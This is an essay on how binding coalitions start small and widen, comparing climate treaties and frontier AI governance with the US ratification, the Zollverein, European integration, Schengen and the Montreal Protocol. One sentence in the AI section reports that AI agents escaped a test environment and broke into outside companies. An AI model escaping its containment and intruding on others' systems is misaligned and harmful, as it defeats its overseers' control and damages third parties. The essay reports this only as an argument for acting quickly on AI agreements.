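# Binding coalitions that start small and widen: federations, climate treaties and AI governance

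## Why start with a few: the problem and the basic terms

A coalition of the willing is a group of states or firms that adopts rules among its members without waiting for general agreement. Some keep their original members, while others admit newcomers until their rules cover most of the relevant states or firms, as the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, eventually did. Several federations and customs unions of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries also grew from a small core. Climate negotiators have tried to repeat this pattern, and since 2023 so have governments and companies concerned with frontier AI. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them.

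Starting with a few countries is appealing when a rule does little for a country that adopts it alone and countries will not all adopt it at once. Limits on greenhouse gas emissions fit this description, and many people in AI policy think limits on risky AI development do too.

### Why each prefers that others go first

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost of cutting. The benefit, a slightly more stable climate, goes to every country, including those that cut nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good because nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. A free rider enjoys the benefit of others' restraint without sharing the cost. Marketplace's *Could ‘free riders’ derail climate talks?* (2015) compares free riding to a group project in which some members let the others do the work.

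A government can tax or prohibit activities within its own country, but no such authority exists between countries. The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, traces this to the principle of sovereignty associated with the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia. Under this principle, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so any state can stay out. Nordhaus also describes free-riding across time, in which the present generation saves the cost of cutting emissions and later generations live with the damage.

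An AI company is in a similar position. If it holds back a model for more safety testing, it loses revenue and perhaps its lead, while its competitors and the public share the benefit of a lower risk of a serious accident. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may supply too little safety for this reason. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' views that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want the same rules for all at the same time, with a neutral party checking. The title of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for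 safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) refers to a standard problem in game theory, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

Frontier AI may not be a free-rider problem. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), if no actor gains by departing alone from a safety rule, universal adherence can sustain itself, and the problem is one of assurance. Each party would hold back if it were confident that the others were doing so, and credible inspection might be enough to give it that confidence. In a free-rider problem, inspection is not enough, because a party that is certain of everyone else's restraint still gains by breaking the rule. Whether frontier AI is an assurance problem or a free-rider problem depends on how much a developer or a state expects to gain by racing past rivals that have stopped. Researchers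 have not settled this question. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, found that papers on the subject largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions, and disagree mainly on whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

### An agreement among all, or among a few

International negotiations usually proceed by consensus, which lets the least willing country limit what the others can agree. Suppose that nine countries would accept a 40 per cent cut in emissions and a tenth country would accept only 5 per cent. If all ten must agree on a single figure, it will be 5 per cent. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious program. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) cites a database of international environmental regimes in which parties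 relied in practice on unanimity or consensus in 79 per cent of cases, although the treaty texts prescribed it in only 47 per cent.

The law has exceptions, which Hovi and Sprinz wrote their article to identify. Some bodies decide by vote instead of requiring unanimity. A reluctant state has a real veto only if the others cannot do without it, and sometimes they can buy its consent. Unanimity can also favour ambition, because where a rule stays in place until everyone agrees to change it, the keenest party can block its repeal. Advocates of starting small could make more of this, since a few keen states can set demanding rules first, and newcomers who want weaker ones then need the founders' consent.

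But a small coalition that leaves out reluctant states also leaves whatever they emit or build outside its rules. Nordhaus summarises decades of theory by saying that climate coalitions tend to be "either small or shallow", because the more the members ask of one another, the more each of them gains by leaving. Regulated activity can also move from members to non-members, which is called leakage. If a coalition charges its cement makers for carbon, a company may close a kiln at home and open one in a non-member state, which moves some of the emissions instead of cutting them. Blomquist and colleagues call it "regulatory flight" when AI developers shift their work to places with lighter rules.

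Even the broader efforts on AI are small in practice. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles exist, but only a few states take part continuously in the most significant collaborations.

### Committing, joining and checking

An agreement is binding if it creates an obligation whose breach has a legal or agreed consequence. A declaration of intent creates no such obligation. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the test is whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. A document's title is a poor guide to this. The 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, for example, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states aspirations. For most large treaties, a state signs first, then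 obtains approval at home, and becomes bound only when it ratifies. A looser arrangement is pledge and review, under which each party sets its own target, reports on it, and is expected to raise it at intervals.

Few states want to carry an obligation alone, so most treaties contain an entry-into-force threshold, the number or weight of ratifications at which the agreement begins to bind those that have ratified. A 1956 convention against slavery needed only two states, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty, according to a United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties. A threshold can also name particular states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty is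 therefore not in force, although it had 179 parties in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The High Seas Treaty on marine biodiversity, which governments adopted in June 2023, needed ratification by any sixty states. It entered into force on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. Naming states ensures that those with the largest stake are in from the start, but it gives each of them a veto and, according to the United Nations handbook, normally causes delay.

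A holdout is an actor that stays outside a coalition, either to free ride or to extract better terms. For example, the owner of the last house on the route of a new road may refuse to sell until the price goes up. Free riders can also join a coalition and then do little. Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, therefore treat the temptation to stay out and the temptation not to comply after joining as separate problems.

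Verification is how members check that others are keeping their promises. It can begin before the obligation is legally binding. The test-ban treaty's organisation has a working system for detecting nuclear explosions, and its annual report, CTBTO (2026), says the treaty and its verification regime have helped build a powerful norm against testing. The norm does not depend on meeting a legal threshold, but it gives members less to invoke against a state that resumes tests than a binding obligation would.

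Widening a treaty means adding members, and deepening it means placing more obligations on them. States that did not take part at the outset usually join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Deepening need not involve every member, because an optional protocol lets some parties take on further obligations among themselves while the other parties' obligations stay the same. For example, an optional protocol to the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets individuals bring complaints against states that have accepted the protocol. The United Nations Treaty Collection calls the result a "two-tier system".

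### Three ways to change an outsider's choice

To widen, a coalition has to change what an outsider gains by staying out. It can reserve a benefit for members, penalise outsiders, or pay newcomers.

A club is a coalition that reserves a benefit for members or imposes a penalty on outsiders. Nordhaus argues that a club succeeds only if its members have something worth sharing, each member gains even after paying its dues, excluding or penalising outsiders is cheap, and no member wants to leave. Trade agreements can meet these conditions, because a country that lowers its own barriers gains access to the other members' markets. A stable climate benefits everyone, including outsiders, so a climate club has to use some other benefit or a penalty. In the club designed by Gersbach and colleagues, members pay an initial fee into an investment fund, which pays money back over the years only to members,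 according to how much they have cut their emissions.

The usual penalty is a ban, tariff or border charge that members impose on trade with non-members. Nordhaus calls this an external penalty, because it comes from outside the problem that the treaty addresses. With an internal penalty, members can respond only by reducing their own restraint. Under a treaty to protect whales, for example, members can put a duty on an offender's exports without harming whales, whereas killing more whales in reply would defeat the treaty's purpose. For AI, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies jointly make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards and apply border measures to uncertified AI services. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once the penalty for breaking safety rules exceeds the cost of following them, caution gives a developer an advantage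 over its rivals.

Whether market access counts as a benefit or a penalty depends on what outsiders had before. A new privilege for members is a benefit. But a country that loses a privilege it already had sees the loss as a penalty, and is likely to retaliate or go to court.

Payment suits outsiders that would otherwise lose by joining, such as a poor country that depends on coal. But it is expensive. In *Side payments*, a modelling study of climate clubs, the transfers ran from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Payment also gives a state that was about to join anyway a reason to wait and ask for more.

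The best incentive may change as a coalition grows. In the model of *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, the most effective policy uses only rewards while few cooperate and switches to penalties once cooperation reaches a certain level, although penalties are, according to the paper, very hard to apply between states. Market size also suggests starting with rewards, because a bloc with half of world trade can do an outsider far more harm by closing its markets than three small countries can. The tipping point is the coalition size above which each remaining outsider does better by joining. Below it, growth has to come from persuasion, payment or the members' own patience.

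### Four ways to fail

A coalition stalls when its membership stops growing. Game theorists call a coalition stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies this definition to disease control. A coalition can be stable with only three members, so stability does not necessarily mean success.

A coalition dilutes when its rules weaken as members join. This happens when the least willing party, which the founders left out so they could begin, later joins on its own terms. Dilution is easy to miss because membership keeps growing.

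Coalitions fragment when rival groups form, each with its own rules, as states began to do over AI in 2026. Nordhaus describes a theoretical version, in which identical countries without outside penalties settle into pairs. A coalition unravels when members leave, which is especially tempting where a head start is valuable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares possible AI agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning a resumed race. If members can detect a breach almost at once, a defector may have only hours to turn it into a decisive lead.

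### How climate and AI differ

Emissions come from every economy and accumulate over decades. A climate coalition can therefore begin almost anywhere, and each tonne its members avoid helps, whatever other countries do, unless the polluting activity moves to a country outside the coalition. A country that joins ten years late has done damage, but its later cuts still help.

Frontier AI comes from a few companies in very few countries. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) places the United States and China far ahead of the rest of the world and finds that private corporations, more than states, increasingly control access to the leading models. A full agreement would need fewer signatures than a climate treaty, but the United States and China would have to be among them. When Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March, the United States saw no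 reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China could not accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. Middle powers, meaning other states with some economic or diplomatic weight in AI, can start a coalition without these two, but its rules would more easily govern the use and sale of frontier models than their development.

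Partial coverage may also be worth less. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish problems in which everyone's efforts add up from those in which the weakest link determines the result. They place parts of AI safety in the second group, along with diseases that arise in one place and cross borders. If they are right, a coalition of nine out of ten developers could leave much of the danger with the tenth. Members would also find it harder to tell how well they were doing. AI's impacts are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry, according to IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*.

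An agreement on AI also has to be reached quickly. Axios reports that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. By late July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Treaties can take far longer. *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold* (UN Geneva, 2025) reports that governments negotiated the High Seas Treaty for almost twenty years, and it took more than two further years to enter into force. If an AI agreement took that long, the models it was written for would no longer be in use when it took effect.

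Software also copies easily, which makes leakage harder to reverse. A cement works that has moved abroad can still come under the rules when its new host country joins. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, whatever agreement the developer's government later signs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* concludes that significant capacity for harm is already in circulation. It also concludes that export controls on computing power have only gained time, because more efficient methods keep reducing the computing power needed to build a dangerous system.

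## Federations and unions that grew from a core, 1787 to 1999

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that if a powerful and enlightened people happened to form a republic, other states could join it in a federal union to secure their freedom, and the union could gradually spread. By a republic he meant a state with representative government, which he believed was peaceful by nature. During the 1780s Kant had favoured a federation with the power to coerce its members, but by 1795 he was defending a league without it. He does not explain in this passage how many members a union needs before it is worth having, or what members should do about a neighbour that prefers to stay out, two questions the American states had faced a few years earlier.

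### Nine states out of thirteen

After declaring independence, the thirteen states united under the Articles of Confederation, which gave Congress no power to tax. Congress could change the Articles only if the legislature of every state confirmed the change (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *The Articles of Confederation, Article XIII*, 2024).

In February 1781 Congress asked for a five per cent duty on imports to pay its war debts. Rhode Island alone refused, in November 1782, and its refusal defeated the duty. According to CSAC's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023), some Rhode Islanders feared that a Congress with its own income would no longer depend on the states. Others did not want to pay full value to speculators who had bought war debt cheaply. Congress tried again in 1783. Rhode Island eventually accepted that version, but New York would not accept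 it on Congress's terms, so it failed too.

The convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787 to revise the Articles of Confederation wrote a new constitution instead, and on 31 August it debated how many states would have to ratify it. According to the National Park Service's day-by-day account, two Maryland delegates moved to require all thirteen, but only Maryland supported them. A motion for ten failed, and a motion for nine passed by eight states to three. James Madison of Virginia had proposed requiring at least seven states that were together entitled to at least 33 members of the first House of Representatives. The new government would then have begun with a majority of both the states and the population. Some environmental treaties now use a similar double threshold, which combines a count of countries with a measure of their weight.

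The delegates also limited the new government to the states that ratified. They gave the decision in each state to a specially elected convention, because the legislatures stood to lose power and might have refused.

In *The Federalist 43* (1788), Madison defended letting nine states bring the Constitution into force, arguing that a unanimity rule would have left everyone's interests to "the caprice or corruption of a single member". He found it harder to explain how nine states could abandon an agreement that only all thirteen could change. He appealed first to self-preservation and then to the law of treaties, under which a breach by one party frees the others. He suggested that the states had broken the Articles so often that none was in a position to complain. He wrote only briefly about states that might stay out, saying that they would have no political relation with the members, that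 both sides would still owe each other justice, and that he hoped the case would not arise.

Legal scholars still disagree about the effect of the nine-state threshold. In Graber and Rappaport's *Article VII*, Mark Graber argues that it was meant to bring in all thirteen states. States that ratified early could help write the Bill of Rights and set up the cabinet and the courts. A state that waited could not hold up the Constitution to win better terms, so each ratification made the next more likely. By early 1788, in Graber's view, most conventions were deciding whether to join now or later under worse conditions, rather than comparing the Constitution with the Articles. Michael Rappaport puts more weight on how hard nine was to reach. To get nine states to ratify, the drafters had to give the states more protection than a bare majority might have required, and the Constitution's supporters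 had to promise a bill of rights. The two arguments are compatible, since they apply to different periods. Undecided states had much more bargaining power before the ninth ratification than after it.

New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify the Constitution on 21 June 1788. Virginia followed four days later by 89 votes to 79, and New York in July by 30 to 27. Without them, the union would have lacked its most populous state, Virginia, and the land link to New England through New York. North Carolina ratified in November 1789.

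### How Rhode Island came in

The Country party, which drew its support from indebted farmers, had governed Rhode Island since 1786. It issued £100,000 in paper money and, as the notes lost value, used them to pay off the state's war debt. By October 1789 fifteen paper dollars were worth one dollar in coin. The Constitution prohibited state paper money, so the party had a strong reason to keep Rhode Island out of the Union until the debt was paid off. Its legislators repeatedly rejected motions for a ratifying convention. In March 1788 they held a referendum, and voters rejected the Constitution by 2,714 to 238. Supporters of the Constitution in Newport and Providence boycotted the vote. By September 1789, CSAC reports, the state had paid or cancelled its entire debt, and party leaders began to look for a way to ratify without seeming to change their minds.

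Meanwhile the state tried to keep some benefits of membership without joining. In May 1789 its legislature provided for the same import duties that Congress was about to set, hoping to avoid economic sanctions. The Constitution's local supporters called this "sham acquiescence". Congress then gave Rhode Island until 15 January 1790 to call a convention. Two days after the deadline, the upper house split four to four, and Governor John Collins cast the deciding vote in favour of calling one. His party dropped him from its list of candidates that March. The convention met the same month and adjourned without voting on the Constitution.

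On 18 May 1790, the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island. It would bar American ships from entering the state and Rhode Island ships from entering other states, with the same restrictions on trade by land. Offenders would forfeit their goods, pay $500 and spend up to six months in prison. It would also require Rhode Island to pay $25,000 as its share of the Confederation's expenses. In *John Adams to William Ellery, 19 May 1790*, Vice President Adams told a supporter in Newport that the bill had passed "by a great majority", although Voteview, a database of congressional votes, gives the result as 13 to 8. Senator William Maclay, who led the opposition, compared the bill to a highwayman's pistol.

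The bill never became law. Adams expected the House of Representatives to take too long for it to reach Rhode Island before the convention met again on 24 May, and the House did send it to a committee. When the delegates assembled, opponents of the Constitution had a majority of twelve, but on 29 May the convention ratified it by 34 votes to 32. Five opponents voted for it and four did not vote. If one of the five had voted against it, the result would have been a tie.

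Jabez Bowen, a Providence supporter of ratification, wrote to Adams on 14 June that the Senate's bill and its demand for money had caused the state to adopt the Constitution. The threat surely helped, since the other twelve states could do without Rhode Island's trade far more easily than it could do without theirs. But the Country party also had less to lose by joining once the debt was gone. Providence had told its delegates to apply to Congress for protection if the convention failed, so the state risked losing its main ports. On the day of the vote, two towns instructed their delegates to ratify. Patronage played a part too, as Ellery had told Adams that the new governor's support depended on whether an ally kept his post as customs collector at Providence. The margin was only two votes, so any of these could have decided the outcome.

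### The German customs union

After the Napoleonic wars Germany consisted of some forty sovereign states, loosely joined in the German Confederation. They tried and failed to negotiate a common trade policy, and most talks among smaller groups during the 1820s also failed. Prussia had already abolished its internal customs lines in 1818 and set up a single tariff at its outer border, with a target rate of 10 per cent. It applied this tariff to other states' territories that lay inside Prussia, and offered their rulers a fixed payment in compensation. Some rulers resisted for years.

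The customs union that grew from this core, the Zollverein, came into force on 1 January 1834. Its members adopted a common external tariff and removed the tariffs between them. They deducted the cost of guarding the border from customs revenue and shared the rest in proportion to population. A congress of the members met about every three years and made decisions unanimously, so each full member had a veto.

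The revenue was a strong attraction for small states. The Prussian official Ludwig Kühne had noticed that dividing the length of a state's border by its area roughly predicted the share of its customs revenue that would go to collection. The ratio was 0.22 for Prussia but above 1 for Hesse-Darmstadt, which meant that a customs border of its own would cost Hesse-Darmstadt more than it brought in. *The Zollverein and the Formation of a Customs Union* (Ploeckl, 2010) gives the ratios and treaty dates and explains why each state joined.

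| Treaty signed | State | Border-to-area ratio | Main reason for joining, according to Ploeckl |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1828 | Hesse-Darmstadt | 1.06 | Higher customs revenue |
| August 1831 | Hesse-Cassel | 1.13 | Unrest over tariffs; fear of losing transit trade |
| March 1833 | Bavaria and Württemberg | 0.25 and 0.48 | Revenue share; dependence on routes through Prussia's union |
| March 1833 | Saxony | 0.59 | Fear of isolation |
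| May 1833 | Thuringian states | 1.8 to 5.3 | Isolation, complete once Saxony had signed |
| May 1835 | Baden | 0.75 | Loss of access to German markets |
| December 1835 | Nassau | 0.67 | Farmers shut out of neighbouring markets |
| January 1836 | Frankfurt | 8 | Loss of its last free route to the Rhine |
| October 1841 | Brunswick | 2.23 | Dispute with Hanover over a road |
| September 1851 | Hanover | 0.58 | A premium on its share of revenue |
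| March 1852 | Oldenburg | 0.82 | Loss of its last partner outside |

Hesse-Darmstadt's government put its gain at 280,000 florins a year, almost 5 per cent of its budget. Prussia lost money on the arrangement. The treaty alarmed neighbouring states, and in September 1828 Hanover, Saxony, Hesse-Cassel, Bremen and others formed a rival union, the Middle German Commercial Union, with Austria's support. It had no common tariff and did not establish free trade among its members. They promised to keep transit duties low, to improve their roads, and not to join any other customs union while their own treaty lasted. They hoped to force Prussia to negotiate with them as a group.

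Prussia refused and dealt with them separately. It paid two small principalities, Meiningen and Coburg, to let a road to the south cross their land. The rival union's road programme barely started, because its members lacked money and disagreed about routes. Then Hesse-Cassel, which lay between the eastern and western parts of Prussia, broke its promise and joined the Prussian system, splitting the rival union's territory in two. Saxony had already insisted on a right to leave if Prussia's union merged with the one that Bavaria and Württemberg had formed. When the two unions merged in March 1833, Saxony joined them within days.

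### Why Prussia negotiated with one state at a time

Ploeckl argues that each accession made staying out worse for the remaining states, so they became willing to join on less favorable terms. In the model he uses, which comes from trade theory, W(j) is what state j earns if nobody forms a union, and W<sub>F</sub>(j) is what it earns if a group F forms one without it. When W<sub>F</sub>(j) is less than W(j), the union harms outsiders, which Ploeckl calls a negative coalition externality. In Germany this harm included lost trade and tolls, and pressure from farmers and merchants left outside a new customs border.

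He illustrates the logic with four imaginary states. The leader earns 10 alone and three others, B, C and D, earn 8 each, while a union of all four would earn 34. If the leader invites everyone at once, each of the three demands the 8 it already has, which leaves the leader with 10 and no gain. If it signs B first, for 8, C's earnings outside the union fall to 5, so C will join for 5. D's earnings then fall to 2, and D joins for 2. The leader keeps 19, but would have kept only 16 if it had signed D before C. The leader therefore does best to start with the states that would hurt the others most by joining and would be hurt least if the others joined first. Hesse-Darmstadt and Hesse-Cassel were such states.

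The same arithmetic can explain why a union stops growing. In a second example, D's earnings outside the union fall only to 5. The leader would keep 16 with D in the union and 17 without it, so it leaves D out. Ploeckl sees the northern states of Hanover, Hamburg and Bremen in this position. They had access to the sea, so the Zollverein could not isolate them, and Prussia found the price of admitting them too high.

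Prussia's behaviour supports this account. Its finance minister, Motz, listed three considerations for a treaty with Bavaria and Württemberg: Prussia's political position in Germany, the removal of the harm done by the rival union, and financial and economic advantage. But Ploeckl applied the model to a single case whose outcome he already knew, and he infers some of the harm to outsiders from the choices it is supposed to explain. An older explanation, by the economic historian Rolf Dumke, relies on the savings from a shared customs border. Ploeckl accepts that the savings mattered but objects that they cannot explain the order in which states joined, or why the northern states refused to join when they would have saved money too. *The Zollverein and the sequence of a customs union* (Ploeckl, 2015) develops the argument about the order.

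Friedrich Lenger, in *Zollverein* (2018), gives a broader mix of motives. Some neighbours depended on Prussia for their exports. Rulers also liked customs income because their parliaments did not control it.

Ploeckl adds in *A novel institution* (2020) that a customs union was better for Prussia than a free trade agreement would have been. In a free trade area, each state keeps its own tariff on outside goods, so traders can bring goods in through the member with the lowest tariff. Hesse-Darmstadt had tried a free trade agreement with low-tariff Baden in 1824 and cancelled it a year later because of smuggling.

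States that joined late generally had less to bargain with. Saxony accepted a share based on population although it imported more per head than the others. The Thuringian states wanted separate memberships but had to share one. Hanover was an exception because it had waited until Prussia badly needed it, which had to do with when the treaties expired.

### Renewal dates as leverage

A member could use its veto to block changes to the rules, but not to keep the agreement from ending. The Zollverein treaties ran for fixed terms, and after a renewal in 1841 they were due to expire at the end of 1853. In 1849 Austria proposed a larger customs union that would include itself, and the southern members were interested. Arnold Price writes in Ohio University's *Zollverein* that Prussia stalled the proposal and then, in autumn 1851, won over Hanover with extraordinary financial and other concessions.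 The southern states could no longer expect to do well outside the Zollverein, so they renewed for another twelve years.

Prussia used the next expiry date more bluntly. In 1862 it signed a trade treaty with France that lowered tariffs considerably, although other members opposed it. In December 1863 it gave notice that it would let the Zollverein treaties lapse in 1865, so members could reject the French treaty only if they were prepared to see the union end. Most of them resented this, Lenger writes, but they needed the Prussian market and accepted the French treaty to get the Zollverein renewed.

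In 1866 Prussia fought Austria and several Zollverein members, but the customs system kept operating throughout the war. After winning, Prussia replaced the members' veto with majority voting.

### Western Europe: the Coal and Steel Community and the Defence Community

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. France asked governments to accept the principle of that authority before negotiations began. Britain, the most reluctant large state, declined, so it had no chance to bargain that principle away when France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg went ahead.

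In April 1951, six states signed the Treaty of Paris, which founded the European Coal and Steel Community. They gave its executive, the High Authority, powers that no member of the Zollverein would have granted to an office in Berlin. The Authority's nine members could not take instructions from governments. They could issue binding decisions, fine companies and raise a levy on coal and steel production, and a new court heard appeals. Lawyers call such a body supranational because its decisions bind a state even if that state disagrees.

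Each founder had something to gain. West Germany regained equal standing and was freed from Allied controls on its heavy industry, and France secured access to German coal. A levy on German and Dutch coal paid for subsidies to Belgium's high-cost mines. But the High Authority was weaker in a crisis than the treaty suggested. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, it asked for emergency powers over production, and the governments refused.

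In October 1950, a few months after the Korean War began, France proposed a European army, partly to rearm West Germany without recreating a German national force. France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. All six had to ratify it. By the summer of 1954, West Germany and the Benelux countries had done so, and Italy was waiting for France. On 30 August the French National Assembly rejected the treaty by 319 votes to 264, on a procedural motion that ended the debate. Opponents objected to German rearmament and to losing control of the French army.

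Requiring fewer ratifications might not have saved the European Defence Community treaty. The US Constitution could take effect in nine states without Rhode Island, but a European army intended to reassure France about Germany made little sense without France. Within months of the treaty's failure, the governments chose a looser arrangement in which West Germany joined NATO and Britain promised to keep troops on the continent.

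### Joining late

The six returned to economics with the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1957. Any European state could apply, but every existing member had to consent and then ratify the terms. Britain and six other countries formed a looser group, the European Free Trade Association, in 1960, but Britain applied to join the Community only a year later. President Charles de Gaulle of France vetoed British entry in 1963 and again in 1967. One founder's opposition thus kept the Community from admitting willing applicants until 1973, when Britain, Ireland and Denmark joined.

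By then applicants had to accept the existing body of Community law, known as the acquis. They could negotiate extra time to adapt, but very little of the content. Fishing is a well-known example. In June 1970, just as negotiations with four applicants were opening, the six members agreed that members' boats should have equal access to one another's waters. All four applicants had rich fishing grounds and had taken no part in the decision. They obtained temporary exceptions, but Norway's voters still rejected membership in 1972, partly because of fishing. A latecomer can change the rules from inside, but it may take years. Britain joined, found that the rules on farm spending and contributions cost it a good deal, and did not win a lasting rebate until 1984.

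Entry conditions became more explicit as more countries applied. In 1993 the members required candidates from central and eastern Europe to have stable democratic institutions, a market economy able to withstand competition, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. These conditions reduced the risk of dilution, because a government had to change its own laws before it could vote on Community laws.

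### Schengen

By the 1980s the Community had ten members, and they could not agree to abolish passport checks at their common borders. Britain in particular wanted to keep its own. In June 1985 five of them, France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, signed an agreement outside the Community treaties, at Schengen in Luxembourg. The Benelux countries had already removed checks among themselves. France and West Germany had begun to relax theirs in 1984, after lorry drivers blocked roads to protest against border delays.

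Once internal checks disappear, a person who enters through the weakest external border can travel to every member. The five therefore signed a second, much more detailed convention in 1990, with common rules on external borders and visas and a shared police database. They took until March 1995 to put it into practice, by which time Spain and Portugal were ready to take part.

Only Community members could join, and the existing participants kept their checks on travellers from a new member until they were satisfied that it could control its external borders. Italy signed in 1990, but the others did not begin to lift checks on travellers from Italy until October 1997. Withholding the main benefit until the others had checked a state's performance dealt with the problem of members that join and then do little.

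By 1997 nearly every member of the European Union had signed the Schengen agreement, and in May 1999 the Treaty of Amsterdam brought the Schengen rules into EU law. Britain and Ireland stayed out but could ask to join parts of the system if all the participants agreed. Future EU members had to accept the rules in full. Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU, agreed to apply the rules and to adopt later changes without a vote on them. They did so to preserve the passport-free area that the Nordic countries had shared since the 1950s.

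### Military threats, economic gain and geography

The American political scientist William Riker would have doubted that others could freely copy such examples. In *Federalism* (1964), he argued that a federation is a bargain between politicians that requires two conditions. Those who offer the bargain must want to expand their territory without conquest, usually to meet an outside threat or prepare for aggression. Those who accept it must want protection from such a threat or a share in what the larger state may win.

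The United States fits Riker's condition fairly well. Graber notes that Georgia wanted help in its conflicts with Native American nations, and *The Federalist* warned that separate confederacies would fight one another. But critics object that a threat can equally well lead states to form an alliance, so it cannot by itself explain why they federate. After 1954, for example, Western Europe met the Soviet threat through NATO. Riker's condition can also be applied too loosely. He attributed Nigeria's federation of 1954 mainly to the ambitions of neighbouring Ghana under Kwame Nkrumah, although Ghana was still a British colony.

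The Zollverein and Schengen grew largely on economic gain and convenience. They show that states will accept binding rules over a limited field without a common enemy, but they do not refute Riker, because neither was a federation. Politics still played a part. Motz put Prussia's position in Germany first on his list, and some historians regard the Zollverein as a bulwark against France. The Defence Community, the most military of the European projects, was the one that failed. A defender of Riker could reply that by August 1954 Stalin was dead and the Korean War was over, so the threat seemed less urgent.

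Geography limits the comparison more than Riker's theory does. The American and German states already belonged to a common political body and mostly shared a language. The Europeans had neither advantage to the same degree, but they traded heavily with one another across land borders. Exclusion hurt outsiders because they were neighbours of the members. Rhode Island had members of the union on every landward side, and Saxony faced a single customs border all around it. Hamburg and Bremen, which had their own ports and overseas trade, resisted the Zollverein longest and entered the German customs area only in 1888, seventeen years after becoming part of the German Empire. A coalition of distant countries has to create pressure to join by other means, such as the tariffs on outsiders that economists now propose for climate agreements.

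## The Montreal Protocol, 1985 to today

The states that agreed in 1987 to limit ozone-depleting chemicals were spread across several continents, so they could not surround an outsider with a customs border as Prussia had done. Instead, they restricted trade in the chemicals, and from 1990 they offered poorer countries money to join. The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. They have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

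### The Toronto Group

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Manufacturers used CFCs, which were cheap and stable, in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. Within a few years the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFCs in spray cans. The European Community, whose companies exported large amounts of CFCs, did much less.

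International negotiations began in 1982, and the following year Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed worldwide controls. Together with Canada, Switzerland and the United States, they became known as the Toronto Group, after the city where they met in 1984. The group wanted other countries to stop using CFCs in most spray cans, while the European Community proposed a cap on production capacity. Richard Benedick, who later led the American negotiators, observed that each side was asking the other to do what it had already done itself. The Toronto Group had largely stopped using CFC sprays, and European factories had so much spare capacity that they could have increased production for years under a cap.

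Neither side gave way, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on any chemical. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, and the negotiators agreed separately to resume talks on a protocol with controls. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. The cause was still uncertain, and Benedick writes that the negotiators deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions. The discovery still made ozone depletion a much more prominent issue.

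When talks resumed in December 1986, the United States wanted to cut CFCs by as much as 95 per cent, while the European Community would accept little more than a freeze. They settled on a 50 per cent cut. The table shows how participation grew afterwards. Its 1997 figure comes from the OECD.

| Date | Stage | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention adopted | 20 states and the European Community signed |
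| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol adopted | 24 states and the European Community signed |
| January 1989 | Protocol entered into force | 29 states and the European Community had ratified |
| 1997 | Tenth anniversary | 163 parties |
| September 2009 | Timor-Leste ratified | 196 parties, including every UN member |
| November 2026 | Most recent count | 198 parties |

### The first limits and the entry threshold

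To enter into force, the Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The United States and the European Community each used more than a quarter of the total, so the treaty had little chance of starting without both. When it took effect on 1 January 1989, its parties accounted for more than four fifths of consumption.

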